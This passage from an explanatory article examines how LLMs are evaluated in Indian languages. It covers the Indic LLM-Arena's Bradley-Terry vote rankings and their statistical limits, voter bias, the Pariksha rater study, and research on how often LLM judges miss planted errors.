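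None of these studies measures how well an LLM answers a code-mixed question. Khapra co-authored a dataset of code-mixed conversations, which IIT Madras lists under 2018, but it predates today's LLMs. The Indic LLM-Arena is a more promising source because it accepts mixed-language prompts. Its votes could show which models handle Hinglish best, provided AI4Bharat ranks the models separately on those prompts.

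### How the Arena turns votes into a ranking

A user types or speaks a prompt in any language or mixture, as Khan explains in the launch post, sees two anonymous answers, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. After thousands of such votes, AI4Bharat ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, as the INDIC-BIAS team did with castes and religions. If A and B have scores *a* and *b*, and each strength in that formula is e raised to the score, then:

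P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. That is about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings.

A hundred votes leave a good deal of doubt. The 95% range for A's true win rate is approximately:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

So model A might win anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time, and its lead might be almost nothing or more than 140 Elo points. If the same 100 votes were split evenly across ten languages, with six wins for A in each, the range for any one language would be about 30% to 90%, which is too wide to tell which model was better in Tamil, for example.

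Close contests need far more votes. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,400 votes, and doing so separately in each of the 22 scheduled languages takes nearly 53,000 in total. The Bradley-Terry model reduces the number needed somewhat, because it also uses A's results against C and D to estimate how A compares with B, but it cannot make up for a lack of votes in a particular language.

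The site had no leaderboard at launch. Khan promised one once there were enough votes to reduce the statistical uncertainty, with separate rankings by language to follow, but gave no target number of votes or date. It is unclear whether AI4Bharat has published a ranking since. Any ranking will be hard to interpret without the number of votes in each language.

### Who votes, and for what

Collecting more votes does not correct for an unrepresentative group of voters. Suppose model A wins 45% of votes in Hindi and 70% in Tamil. If four-fifths of the votes are in Hindi and the rest are in Tamil, A wins 50% overall and looks no better than its rival. If the votes are split evenly between the two languages, A wins 57.5%, although neither model has changed. Ranking models separately in each language would solve this example, but it would not make the voters representative. The Tamil speakers who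 seek out a site for comparing LLMs are probably younger, more urban and more comfortable with English than most. The women in the Bhojpuri study, by contrast, often had no smartphone of their own.

Voters may also prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one. Khan and Khapra have made this objection themselves. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, with Khapra as last author, warned that evaluation by non-experts had turned into "vibe checks", and cited the paper behind Chatbot Arena. A year later, Khan and his colleagues modelled their own site on Chatbot Arena, which is now called LMArena.

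The two positions can be reconciled. A Tamil speaker is an excellent judge of whether an answer reads like natural Tamil, or whether a gift would embarrass the guest who brought it, but may not know whether the recommended dose of pesticide is safe. The Arena is therefore well suited to questions of language and manners, but poorly suited to medicine and law.

Companies can also game a voting site by entering many private versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, raised this problem at LMArena. If a company enters ten equally good versions, each of which would win half its votes in the long run, then after 100 votes each, the highest score will be about 58% on average through luck alone, an apparent lead of about 54 Elo points. Discarding the votes used to pick the best version and collecting new ones corrects this. Khan's post invites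 companies to submit models and sets no limit on the number of versions.

Google supplies the computing credits. The Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud & IIT Madras Launch Indic Arena* shows how close the project was to the company's sales effort, because the same press release invited Indian businesses and public bodies to use new capacity for Gemini. Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but it doesn't affect decisions that voters don't see, such as which models to include, how often to match them and which suspicious votes to throw out. AI4Bharat runs the site independently, which is one answer to the worry about Google's influence. Khan's promise to release the anonymised data and code is a better one, because it would let anybody recompute the ranking.

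Microsoft and the data-work organisation Karya avoided self-selection by recruiting the raters for *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). The study collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. An even spread would give each model 300 evaluations per language, enough to estimate a 60% win rate to within about six percentage points. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B consistently did best in most of the languages.

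Recruiting raters lets the organisers choose who rates the answers and make sure that Odia gets as much attention as Hindi. However, recruited raters assess answers to other people's questions, whereas an Arena user who wants to know how to renew a ration card has a reason to care whether the reply is good. Recruited raters are still the better choice for ranking models by language, because a public site cannot ensure that Odia speakers take part.

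### Can a model do the marking?

Watts and colleagues also ran 30,000 evaluations with an LLM as the rater. An LLM judge can run overnight and costs very little. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), from Khapra's team, tests whether such judges notice mistakes. The team took answers to 500 English prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo spoil them in 22 ways, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or replacing πr² with 2πr. Graduate students reviewed the changes. The set has 2,400 altered answers, including 516 harmless rewrites that should not lose marks.

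The five judge models missed more than half of the errors on average. The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge without a reference answer.

| How GPT-4-Turbo judged | Writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
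| One answer, with a marking scheme | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Two answers, with detailed rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| One answer, beside a correct one | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The last row uses a more forgiving definition of success than the first two, which may account for some of the large apparent benefit of giving the judge a correct answer for comparison. In the first two rows, the judge had to give the spoiled answer a different score from the original. In the last row, any score below full marks counted as catching the error, so a judge could do well simply by rarely giving full marks. Llama-3-70B missed at most 5% of errors by this measure, but gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

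These judges date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger models, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, because anyone who wants to use a new judge for Marathi can plant errors in Marathi answers and count how many the judge finds.

In the second study, Doddapaneni and colleagues tested whether an automatic judge could mark answers in languages that have few reference answers. They had translators put 500 prompts from existing test sets into Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Urdu, German and French. They then trained a small judge, Hercule, for each language. It reads the question and answer in that language, but the marking scheme and reference answer in English. They used GPT-4o to translate 100,000 training examples into each language because translating them by hand was impractical. Experts checked a sample of 100 per language and rejected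 fewer than 5%.

GPT-4o had also written test answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked them. Hercule's agreement with the intended scores was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o as a judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were more mixed when three native speakers marked real answers from three other models. Hercule's scores correlated with theirs more closely than GPT-4o's did in Telugu (0.74 against 0.62), Urdu and Bengali, but less closely in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61).

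So machine-translated data can train a useful judge. This result from Khapra's own team counts in favour of translation, but it has no bearing on whether translated questions make a good test. The English reference answers are more worrying. If a user asks in Hindi for a housewarming gift and the English reference answer recommends wine, the judge may mark down a model that suggests sweets. The study would be unlikely to expose that mistake, because its prompts were translations and GPT-4o wrote the reference answers in English. A judge for Indian questions needs a reference answer that somebody in India has written or approved, even if it is in English.

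The native speakers are a warning against treating human marking as the truth. Their agreement with one another was only 0.38 in Hindi and 0.46 in Urdu. If those figures are ordinary correlations between pairs of markers, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* markers:

reliability = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.38 between markers, the average score from three markers has a reliability of about 0.65, and it takes seven markers to pass 0.8. One person reading each Hindi answer would therefore be a weak check.

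When people call for human verification, there is good reason to distinguish between checking questions and marking answers, because marking has to be repeated for every new model. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions in 22 languages, people would have to check 22,000 questions and their reference answers once. Marking by hand would mean reading 22,000 answers per model, or 154,000 readings if seven people marked each answer. A judge model could do most of the marking, with several people marking a sample in each language to find its errors.
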